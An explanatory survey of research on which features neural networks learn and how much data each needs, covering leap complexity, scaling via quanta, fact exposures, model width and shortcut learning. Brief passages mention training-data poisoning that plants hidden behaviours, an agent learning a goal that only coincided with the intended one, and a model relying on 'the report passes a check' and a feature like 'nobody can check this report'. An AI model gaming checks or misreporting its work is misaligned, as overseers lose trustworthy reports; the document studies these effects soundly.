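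Another experiment used ordinary SGD on 100 switches. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 switches, so the products added four, four and five new switches in turn. The network learned the products in that order, with a plateau before each drop in error. It took roughly d steps to find x₁, d³ for each leap of four and d⁴ for the leap of five.

These counts assume a new example at every step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with repeated passes over the data, the smallest achievable number of examples is about d^(leap/2), or d if that is larger. For the three switches, that would be about 31,600 instead of a million. Barak and colleagues also found that networks could learn parities from far fewer than dᵏ examples if training continued long enough. The networks first memorised the sample and only later became accurate on new inputs, a delay known as grokking.

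### Transforming the labels

The leap can overstate a target's difficulty because it assumes the learner uses the labels unchanged. The label y = z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with every quadratic in z, but y² is correlated with z² − 1. The average of their product is 36, because inputs far out along the hidden direction tend to have large positive or negative labels. A learner could therefore look for that direction by collecting the examples with the most extreme labels and finding the direction in which their inputs are most spread out.

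Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) allow for such transformations in *The Generative Leap*. At each stage, they consider every function of the label and the hidden directions already found. They take the lowest degree at which any of these functions correlates with a polynomial in the directions still hidden. The *generative leap*, k, is the largest of these degrees over all stages.

An efficient algorithm can find the hidden directions from about d^(k/2) examples, or d if that is larger. A broad class of tests, based on low-degree polynomials, provably cannot detect the hidden structure from substantially fewer. Many theorists see this failure as good evidence, though not proof, that no efficient method that tolerates noise would succeed with so few examples.

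For many familiar targets, k is at most 2, so about d examples are enough. Damian and colleagues prove this for polynomials, for regions bounded by several flat surfaces, and for continuous functions made of linear pieces. The last group includes networks of any depth built from the hidden units in the bulb example. They also show that mixing the hidden inputs with almost any linear transformation brings k down to 2 or less, so targets that need more data are fragile exceptions.

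The parity of r Gaussian inputs, meaning the sign of z₁z₂…z_r, is one of those exceptions. Its label takes only two values, so transforming the label can only shift and rescale it, and k remains equal to r. With r = 3 and d = 1,000, learning the parity takes about 1,000^1.5, or 31,600, examples. If the label were the product z₁z₂z₃ itself, including its size, the target would be a polynomial and learning it would take about a thousand examples. Recording only yes or no when a graded label is available can therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed to learn a feature.

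All these rates describe growth with d, and the constants can be large. Damian and colleagues construct a target with k = 2 for which they expect the number of examples needed to grow exponentially with the number of hidden directions.

Their algorithm builds a matrix from pairs of examples and takes the hidden directions from its leading eigenvectors, rather than training a neural network. But gradient descent can also transform labels if it reuses examples. The first update on an example changes the weights by an amount that depends on its label, and the second update then depends on the label both directly and through that change. Damian and colleagues cite several studies showing that SGD with reused examples can learn targets with one hidden direction, using a number of examples determined by the transformed labels.

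### Gradient descent near the limit

*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to targets with several hidden directions. It proved that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn many such targets from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. Any method needs roughly d examples to determine the directions, so none could do much better.

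In their analysis, the early steps of training repeatedly multiply each hidden unit's weights by the same matrix, which gradient descent in effect computes from the data. Each multiplication strengthens the hidden directions relative to the sampling noise. For the hidden directions to stand out after T steps on the same dataset, the number of examples must be at least about d^(1+1/T). With d = 1,000, this is

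- 1,000,000 examples after one step;
- about 31,600 after two;
- 10,000 after three.

More training can thus replace data, up to a point. After too many steps, all the units line up with the strongest hidden direction, and the network loses the weaker directions. The best number of steps grows very slowly, as the square root of log d.

The proof requires several conditions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of hidden directions.
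- A single transformation of the label, which the choice of loss function determines, must reveal all of those directions through correlations of degree two. This excludes targets in which one direction becomes visible only after the learner has found another.
- Training must adjust the two layers separately, on different data, from very small starting weights.

The loss function matters because it determines how the label enters the gradient. Squared error uses the label as it is, while the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, effectively transforms it. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a target made of two fourth-degree polynomials and found that the choice strongly affected learning.

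"Near the limit" describes what happens as d becomes very large. If the strongest hidden direction has twice the signal of the weakest, the number of examples their theorem shows to be enough at d = 1,000 is about 15 million times a constant that they do not specify. The true requirement may be much lower. In a small experiment with two hidden directions and four hidden units, they looked for the smallest α for which d^α examples were enough, and found that it fell towards 1 as d increased.

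### Networks compared with fixed features

These savings depend on the network's ability to change its features during training. A *fixed-feature* method, such as a kernel method, uses features set before training and learns only how to weight them. Abbe and colleagues show that such methods need at least about d^D examples to learn a polynomial of degree D, whether or not it is a staircase. A fixed-feature method cannot concentrate on products involving x₁ after finding that x₁ matters.

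The table gives the approximate number of examples for d = 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The figures for online SGD follow from the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues.

| Target | Leap | Enough to determine the function | Online SGD | Fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | a few dozen | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | a few dozen | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
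| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | a few dozen | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a similar gap on data that are more like images. Each input is a combination of patterns, and the label depends on how many patterns from an unknown relevant set are present. They proved that a two-layer network learns this task by gradient descent, while a method with fixed features would need exponentially many of them to match it.

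They then changed only the inputs, so that every pattern appeared independently with probability 1/2. No statistical-query method with a reasonable number of queries can do even slightly better than chance on the resulting family of tasks. The labels follow the same kinds of rule in both versions, including parities, but only in the first is each relevant pattern guaranteed to correlate with the label by itself. How hard a feature is to learn therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the feature's form, and most of the theorems above assume inputs with no structure. Barak and colleagues leave open how often real tasks, such as writing programs, contain searches that resemble parity.

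Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, propose a rougher calculation that also applies to deeper networks and to the attention layers of transformers. It starts from the probability p that a network with random weights happens to match the target closely. The number of examples must then be at least

(2r/e) × ln(1/p),

where r is the strength of the penalty on large weights, relative to the training error, and e is the average squared error of random networks on the training data. If r = e and p is e^(−1,000) (here e is the base of natural logarithms), the bound is 2,000 examples. Computing p is usually too hard, so they estimate it by comparing a few simple ways in which the network could represent the feature. Their method reproduces several known growth rates, but it describes networks after very long training. It therefore leaves out the initial search,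 which accounts for most of the cost of a parity.

### Features with the same form and different costs

Features of the same form can need very different amounts of data. Suppose the label is x₁ + 0.01x₂ plus random noise of about the same size as x₁. Each term depends on a single input, and the target has leap 1. But the label's correlation with x₂ is a hundred times weaker than its correlation with x₁, so detecting it takes about 100² = 10,000 times as many examples. The growth rates in the theorems leave out constants, and the effect of such coefficients is in those constants.

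The theorems also assume that every example provides information about the target, which describes a large collection of text poorly. "The capital of France is Paris" and "the capital of Tuvalu is Funafuti" are facts of the same form, and a network could represent one as easily as the other. But the first fact may appear thousands of times in a language model's training data before the second appears once.

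## Second account: rare features wait for enough exposures and enough room

On the second account, the amount of data a network needs to learn a feature depends mainly on how often the feature appears and how much it lowers the loss when it does.

An *exposure* is one occurrence in the training data of an example that carries the feature or fact. If a network needs τ exposures to learn a feature, and a fraction p of the data carries that feature, the dataset must contain about τ/p examples. Suppose a skill helps to predict one token in every million (a token is a word or part of a word) and takes 1,000 exposures to learn. The network then needs

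1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000,000 tokens.

An equally difficult skill that helps with one token in ten thousand needs only ten million.

### How rare skills add up to a smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as the training data grow, roughly following a power law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that this can happen even if a network learns each skill abruptly. They call the skills *quanta*. Recalling a particular fact might be one quantum, and continuing a numbered sequence another.

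In the simplest version of the model, each example requires at most one skill, which the network either has or lacks. Every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that require it, so skills differ only in how often they are useful. If we rank them from most to least common, the k-th skill is useful in a share of examples proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive number. With a = 0.4, the tenth skill is useful about 25 times less often than the first, and the thousandth about 16,000 times less often.

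Suppose a network has learned the n most common skills. Its remaining excess loss comes from all the others, so it is proportional to the sum of their frequencies:

(n+1)^(−(1+a)) + (n+2)^(−(1+a)) + … ≈ n^(−a) / a.

The next step is to find n for a given dataset. Among D examples, the number of exposures to the n-th skill is proportional to D × n^(−(1+a)). If every skill needs τ exposures, the rarest skill that the network learns is the one for which this number just reaches τ. Solving for n gives

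n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+a)),

and putting this into the first result gives

excess loss ∝ n^(−a) ∝ D^(−a/(1+a)).

With a = 0.4, ten times as much data gives the network about five times as many skills but only roughly halves the excess loss, because the new skills are all rare. The average loss falls smoothly because it combines many small, sudden improvements.

Hutter (2021) derived the same exponent from an earlier model in which one exposure is enough to learn a feature. Michaud and colleagues point out that this assumption makes the curve much noisier, because whether the network learns a rare feature depends on whether a single example of it happens to be drawn.

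To test their version, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 parity tasks. Each task depended on its own three bits out of the same 100, and extra bits in the input indicated which task applied. The most common task made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. All the tasks had the same form, so nothing in the first account implies that one would need more exposures than another.

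The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. They succeeded at each task only above an approximate threshold of data, while their average loss fell smoothly. The predicted effect of frequency on training time was less accurate. If every task took the same number of exposures, a task 100 times rarer would take 100 times as many training steps. In the experiment, the steps grew as p^(−0.81), where p is the task's frequency, so such a task took about 42 times as many. Frequency therefore explained most of the difference between tasks, but rare tasks needed somewhat fewer exposures than common ones.

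Evidence from real language models is weaker. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, this account also predicts that loss falls in proportion to network size raised to the power −a. Michaud and colleagues measured this exponent as 0.083 in Pythia, a family of language models, after excluding the largest model because it did not fit the trend. The formula then gives a data exponent of about 0.077, so halving the excess loss would take about 8,500 times as much data. But the exponents they measured over the course of training were lower, from 0.037 to 0.06.

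Michaud and colleagues also looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply once, but for most it fell at several sizes. Most tokens may depend on several skills, or learning may be gradual, and they call their assumption that skills are discrete probably their riskiest. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a related model in which networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues also treat skills as independent, although a network may need some skills before it can learn others.

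### How many exposures a fact needs

Exposures are easiest to count when the feature is a fact. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that language models' accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that contained the relevant entity. But a document can mention Tuvalu without naming its capital, so counting documents overstates exposures to the fact.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and adding them to the training data. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, one of which was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, they generated 200 to 300 short documents per language, such as advertisements and forum replies, that stated or implied it in different ways. They mixed these documents into the training text of models with 360 million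 parameters (weights), then tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions.

In English, accuracy was 34% for facts the model had never seen. It rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at 96% after around 1,000. Gaber and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which 1,000 exposures gave near-perfect recall of facts in synthetic text. In their main experiments, Gaber and colleagues trained models of this size on about 7.2 billion tokens, so 1,000 exposures would mean one for every 7.2 million tokens.

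Each additional exposure adds less than the one before, so the curve has no sharp threshold. A few hundred exposures already give much of the benefit. A fixed τ is therefore a simplification even for facts, and the right value depends on the required accuracy.

How much repeated exposures help also depends on whether the network connects them. Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and Arabic together and found that, for answering questions in one language, an exposure in the other was worth on average 0.9% of an exposure in the same language, which is indistinguishable from zero. They got a similar result with two copies of English that differed only in using separate sets of tokens. When they forced each word's two tokens to share half of their learned numbers, an exposure in one copy was worth 83% of an exposure in the other. A fact that appears 500 times in English and 500 times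 in Arabic may therefore count as two facts with 500 exposures each.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated how the frequency of a topic and the size of a model combine. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. The topics ranged from some with millions of published works to some with fewer than 50. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

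quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ).

Here quality is a score from 0 to 1, P is the number of parameters and S is the number of published works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Together, P and S accounted for 60% of the variation in quality.

In the middle of the curve, ten times as many published works on a topic raised the quality score by about 0.08. In three of the four model families, ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.22 to 0.24. This comparison probably understates the importance of frequency. Extra papers introduce new facts as well as repeating old ones, so ten times as many papers may mean far fewer than ten times as many exposures to any one reference. The score also covers only the references the models listed, which may be better known than most.

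### Recalling a fact and mastering a rule

The figure of 1,000 exposures applies to recall, since a network can answer a question about Arqous with information given in its training documents. Testing whether a network has learned a rule requires cases that were absent from the training data. Paren's transformers that memorised their 2,400 training strings would have passed a recall test without having learned the parity.

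The number of exposures can also be much larger for a rule. A sentence about Arqous contains the whole fact, but one setting of the thousand switches reveals very little about which three control the bulb. Abbe and colleagues' conjecture implies that online SGD needs about a million examples to find those three switches. If the switch puzzle made up only one in a million examples of a larger dataset, the costs from the two accounts would multiply:

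1,000,000 exposures × 1,000,000 examples per exposure = 10¹² examples.

The quantization model leaves out this interaction because it uses the same τ for every skill. Its parity experiment could not reveal this omission, since all 500 tasks had the same form.

### Utility decides what a small network keeps

So far we have assumed that a network has room for every feature it sees often enough. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They define the *utility* of a feature as

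utility = how often its task appears × how much the feature lowers that task's loss.

A weak feature that is always present can have the same utility as a strong but rare one. If the label is x₁ + 0.01x₂, learning the second term lowers the squared error by 0.01², or 0.0001, on every example. Learning a term with coefficient 1 that matters in only one example in 10,000 would lower the average error by the same amount.

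Huang and colleagues proved that utility determines what a simple network learns. The network receives random numbers and a label that identifies the task. All tasks share a first layer, which compresses the input to N numbers, where N is the width, and each task has its own output layer. The correct output for a task depends on several features, each a different direction in the input, and different tasks use different directions.

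Let λ be the strength of a feature, meaning the amount by which it lowers its task's squared error, and let π be the task's frequency. The feature's utility is then πλ. If the first layer keeps a set of features, the average loss is the total utility of the features it leaves out. The best network of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest utility. A layer could also keep mixtures of features, but the proof rules out any gain from doing so. It writes the loss as

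Tr(M) − Tr(UᵀMU),

where the columns of U are the N directions kept and M combines the features of all tasks, weighted by frequency. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The loss is lowest when U contains the N leading eigenvectors of M, and these are the features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 99.75% of the examples and another makes up 0.25%, and the j-th strongest feature in each task has strength 1/j². The strongest rare feature has a utility of 0.0025. The j-th common feature has a utility of 0.9975/j², which exceeds 0.0025 when j² is below 399, or up to j = 19. Nineteen common features therefore come before the first rare one, and a network needs width 20 to learn anything about the rare task.

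| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Error left on common task | Error left on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 0 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 3.1% | 39% |
| 41 | 39 | 2 | 1.5% | 24% |
| 209 | 199 | 10 | 0.3% | 5.8% |

The percentages are shares of the error the network would make if it kept no features. A network of width 19 could keep the strongest rare feature, but it keeps the nineteenth common one instead because that lowers the average loss slightly more. More data would not change this, because the features' frequencies would stay the same.

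Huang and colleagues trained networks of this kind on a mixture of 32 tasks, and the error on each task closely followed the formula. Training the networks up to ten times longer did not reduce the loss further.

They also explain why gradient descent makes this choice. Examples of the common tasks change the weights only if the network still makes errors on them. If δ is the error that remains on the common tasks, the size of their combined gradient is at most

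2√(μδ),

where μ is the highest utility of any common feature. A wide network can learn nearly all the common features, so δ becomes small and the common examples largely stop moving the weights. In a narrow network δ stays large, and updates from common examples keep overwriting whatever it has learned from rare ones. The rare feature can keep its place only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature in the network.

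An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. They withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps, up to 1,280, and then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch, so the total number of rare examples was the same as in ordinary training. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches but lost it before the next one, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced retention at every width, but far more in narrow networks.

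### Two new tasks in a language model

These networks were linear and far simpler than a language model, so Huang and colleagues pretrained versions of OLMo, an open language model, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The versions had roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and differed mainly in width.

Huang and colleagues added one of two artificial tasks to the text. Both used 100 randomly chosen words, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. Every example consisted of two of these words and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two other words, depending on whether the first value was smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that the value of "address" is smaller than that of "analyze". In the modular addition task, the answer was the word whose value equalled the sum of the two values,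 minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. They kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so they could tell whether a model had learned the rule or memorised the pairs.

The frequency of the added task ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of about 325,000. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could, and did better on both the training and test pairs. On modular addition, only larger models at higher frequencies showed grokking, the delay that Barak and colleagues saw with parities.

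The models also learned more frequent tasks first. Huang and colleagues compared the added comparison task with two similar tasks that occur naturally in the text: completing "it has increased from" some number "to" with a larger number, and adding two numbers below 100.

Changes inside the models matched these results. A model can compare words by their hidden values by arranging all 100 values along a single direction. Modular addition takes several wave-like patterns, because the values wrap around from 99 to 0. Huang and colleagues located these structures by finding parts of the network's activity that affected its answers. The structures developed faster in larger models and at higher frequencies in the training data, and models that had them tended to do well on the test pairs.

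The matched-frequency experiment gave a similar result in OLMo. Each model saw the same number of examples, but the spacing ranged from one example in every batch, through 10 in every tenth batch, to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but models trained with long gaps ended with a higher loss on the task, so the spacing of exposures matters as well as their number.

To look for interference, Huang and colleagues measured the gradient on a group of first-layer units important for the comparison task. They scored its similarity to the direction that would best reduce the loss on that task, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text scored almost exactly zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it scored 0.10 ± 0.09 and varied widely from batch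 to batch, which suggests that ordinary text kept pushing these units back and forth along the direction the task depended on.

This evidence covers one task and one layer, and it shows only that interference and failure occurred together. It would be stronger evidence if the small model learned the task once the interference was removed. Huang and colleagues present their explanation as one of several, because larger models can also represent more functions and learn more from each example. They did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long, so the claim that more data would never help a small model rests mainly on the theorem and the linear networks. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and note that much rarer tasks might behave differently.

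### What a larger model changes

Most of the evidence suggests that a larger model lowers the threshold for all features but still leaves rare ones at a disadvantage, rather than making rare and common features about equally easy to learn.

In the example with two tasks, increasing the width from 20 to 209 cuts the error left on the rare task from 39% to 5.8%. The error left on the common task falls by a larger factor, so the ratio of the rare task's remaining error to the common task's rises from about 13 to 19. Rarer tasks also need wider networks. When strengths fall as 1/j², the first feature of a task with frequency p enters at a width of about 1/√p, so a task 100 times rarer needs a network about ten times as wide.

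The disadvantage of rare features can still become too small to matter. If each task has a limited number of features, a wide enough network can learn all of them and the gap closes. In the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted, a larger model raises the input to the S-shaped curve by the same amount for every topic. Rare topics therefore stay behind common ones, but here too the difference in quality is small near the top of the curve.

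Smith and colleagues suggest a reason for this shape. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so other facts interfere when it recalls one. The typical interference between two facts is about 1/√n, where n is the number of directions. The model can recall a fact if the fact's signal, which grows with its frequency, is stronger than the interference. Having four times as many directions halves the interference, so if the signal is proportional to frequency, the model can recall facts that are half as common. Smith and colleagues call this account a motivation for their formula rather than a derivation, and other accounts could fit the same data.

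A larger model also cannot make up for missing exposures or for exposures it fails to connect. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on English and Arabic, an exposure in one language was still worth only 5.9% of an exposure in the other. That model had about 19 times as many parameters and 19 times as much training text as the smaller one.

Model size also affects whether the number of exposures or their share of the data matters more. In the quantization model, only the number matters, so adding unrelated text does no harm. In the account of Huang and colleagues, adding common text lowers the utility of a rare feature and lengthens the gaps between exposures, so a small model may lose the feature even if the number of exposures stays the same. A model with enough room is less affected. The distinction between number and share also applies to poisoned documents,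 which an attacker plants in training data to teach a model a hidden behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a rare task may cost developers less than training a larger model to learn it.

The utility theorem assumes that the features of different tasks never overlap, so learning one feature does not change how useful another is. Real features often overlap. Suppose that "the report matches the test results" predicts the right label in every training example, while "the report passes a check" predicts it in 99.5% of them. If the two labels are equally common, a network that guesses has an error of 50%, and learning the first feature would remove all of it. But a network that already relies on the second feature has an error of only 0.5%, so learning the first would reduce its error by only a hundredth as much.

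## Third account: simpler features take its place

A network may fail to learn a feature that is common, useful and easy enough to learn on its own, because another feature already predicts the labels. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could reach zero training loss by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and it will usually learn to follow the arrows. The book still contains the information needed to play chess, but once the network follows the arrows, it makes no errors that would push its weights towards learning chess.

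The arrows are a *shortcut*, a simple feature that predicts the label in training but not in the conditions that matter later. An agent makes a similar substitution when it learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Shortcuts are easy to miss when the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* is still true of the most popular benchmarks. Testing a network on unseen pages of the chess book would not reveal that it relies on the arrows, because those pages have arrows too.

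### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect which feature a network uses. *Predictivity* is the share of training examples on which a feature gives the right label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract a feature and learn to rely on it. A large patch of water behind a bird is more available than the shape of its beak, even if the beak predicts the species better.

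The researchers built artificial datasets to vary predictivity and availability independently. Each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and the sign of each number tended to match the label. The core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut had the same or less. The input was a list of 100 numbers in which each feature varied along its own direction. Multiplying the shortcut by a constant made it more available without changing its predictivity.

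The two features were correlated, so even the statistically best classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was multiplied by 64, they over-relied on it even when its predictivity was only 85%. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear networks, whose hidden units only add up weighted inputs, had a much smaller one.

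Their theory gives a simple rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer of the units from the bulb example. Let μ be the distance from zero to the average value of a feature within one class, in standard deviations, and let a be the feature's scale in the input. The network's predictions are more sensitive to the feature with the larger

a × μ.

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the more predictive one. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and approximates how the network learns, so 1.24 illustrates the trade-off but isn't a threshold for real networks.

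Photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell water birds from land birds, using images in which the bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings fell far more than it would for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

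### Networks that ignore the better feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme result in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, a single threshold is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find the simple boundary.

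Shah and colleagues used inputs with 50 features, one simple and 49 complex ones with five bands, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling all 49 complex features didn't affect the network's performance, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. But when they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

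They then made the simple feature uninformative on a tenth of the examples, so a network using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features (now with seven bands) still allowed 100%. The networks kept using the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

The datasets made this easy to see because each had a simple feature that was cleanly separate from the others. In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data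 because the field lacked a general definition of a feature.

### How an easy feature removes the gradient for a harder one

Pezeshki and colleagues explain this behaviour by *gradient starvation*. The explanation starts from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let s be the network's score for the correct label, positive if the network favours that label and larger if it is more confident. With two labels, the loss on the example is

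ln(1 + e^(−s)).

For that example, every weight's gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^s), which falls from 0.5 at s = 0 to 0.0067 at s = 5 and 0.00005 at s = 10.

Suppose that two features always match the label and that the score is the sum of their contributions. The easy feature's values are ten times as large as the hard one's. Training then goes as follows:

- The easy feature's weight receives a gradient ten times as large, and each unit of that weight adds ten times as much to the score. Its contribution therefore grows 100 times as fast.
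- When the easy feature contributes 5 to the score, the hard one contributes only 0.05.
- The examples are now almost perfectly fitted, so the gradient on both weights is about 75 times smaller than at the start.
- Further training slowly increases both contributions, but the hard feature's stays at a hundredth of the easy one's.

If the features sometimes disagree, some gradient remains. In the example of the assistant's reports, the check is right 99.5% of the time. A network that uses only the check does best with a score of ln(0.995/0.005), or about 5.3, in favour of whatever the check indicates. The average gradient factor for "the report matches the test results" is then about 0.01, a fiftieth of its value at the start of training. Half of that 0.01 comes from the 0.5% of examples on which the check is wrong.

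In data like this, a linear model given enough time would still move to the better feature. This may be why Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, since neither of their features predicted every label. A large nonlinear network can instead memorise the few exceptions, which removes the remaining gradient. Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done this. With the 95% feature, they reached between 98% and almost 100% accuracy on the training data, but stayed at about 95% on new examples.

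Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as a case in which strengthening one feature lowers the trained network's final response to another. They prove that when two features overlap slightly in the examples, the stronger one starves the weaker one in very wide networks whose output changes almost linearly with the weights. Their measure of strength combines predictivity and availability, as Hermann and colleagues point out, so the theorem does not show which of them causes the harm. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features starved less frequent ones. A rare feature can therefore be harder to learn both because it has few exposures and because it receives a weak gradient at each one.

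If starvation is the cause, keeping the scores small should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, and tested it on photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, so a network could use being male as a shortcut for predicting dark hair. Standard training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. The new penalty raised that to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. Both methods used the same training images, so a lack of data cannot explain standard training's poor result. However, the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty for this task, and a developer who does not know about the shortcut might not find good values.

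Starvation can also help. If the easy feature stays reliable in use, ignoring weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting.

### What simple features do to a network's internals

A simple feature can dominate a network's internal activity even when the network uses a harder one equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on strings of 32 bits. One output had to copy a single bit, and another had to give the parity of four other bits. Each feature had its own output, so neither could replace the other, and the networks learned both perfectly.

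The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The copied bit explained far more than the parity. The variation due to the copied bit grew while the network was learning the parity, long after it had learned to copy the bit.

Learning order explains part of this gap, which narrowed when networks learned the parity first. A network can also encode a parity in many ways. In networks that had learned the parity first, the gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues counted all activity that depended on the four parity bits. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less of the variation than equally hard features present in half of them.

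This is a problem for methods that summarise a network's activity. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which activity varies most. Using two directions, Lampinen and colleagues could recover the copied bit perfectly but did no better than chance on the parity. They needed at least four directions to recover both. They warn that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activity into interpretable parts, may have the same weakness. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activity with a small squared error, and leaving out a feature that varies little adds little to that error.

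A feature that accounts for little of the variation in a model's activity can still have a large effect on its behaviour. When the researchers shifted the activity along the parity's direction, the parity output flipped but the copied bit did not. So if a summary of a model's internals shows no sign of a complex feature, such as "nobody can check this report", that is weak evidence that the model ignores it. A probe fitted to that feature would give better evidence, but someone has to suspect the feature is there first.

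The bias has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Certain combinations of training method and regularisation also reversed the pattern in the bit-string networks. In the image classifier that Fel and colleagues studied, simple features appeared earlier in training, and the network came to compute its most important features in earlier layers.

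A feature's dominance inside a network can also affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden activity of a finished network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

### Learning as compression

None of this says how much data would make a network give up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to calculate it. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. One way is to send a model, followed by whatever is needed to correct its predictions. The *description length* is the total number of bits in this message:

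total bits = bits to describe the model + sum over examples of −log₂(q),

where q is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A label to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label to which it gave 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits.

Labels that are partly random have some cost under any model. Leaving out this unavoidable part, the expected total for N examples is

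L + N × e,

where L is the length of the model's description and e is the number of excess bits per example. A shortcut has a small L and a larger e. The robust model, which uses the feature that stays reliable when conditions change, has a larger L and (in this case) a smaller e. With few examples the shortcut gives the shorter message, and with many the robust model does. The totals are equal when

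L(robust) + N × e(robust) = L(shortcut) + N × e(shortcut),

which gives the crossover

N = extra bits to describe the robust model ÷ bits it saves per example.

If the robust model takes 10,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, the crossover is at 10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000 examples. If developers add examples that break the shortcut until the saving is 0.5 bits per example, the crossover falls to 20,000.

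If the robust feature is always right, a saving of 0.05 bits means the shortcut fails on about 0.6% of examples, and a saving of 0.5 bits means it fails on 11%. The larger dataset therefore contains about 1,100 examples where the shortcut fails, and the smaller one about 2,200. Most of the other examples fit both features, so they give little evidence for one over the other.

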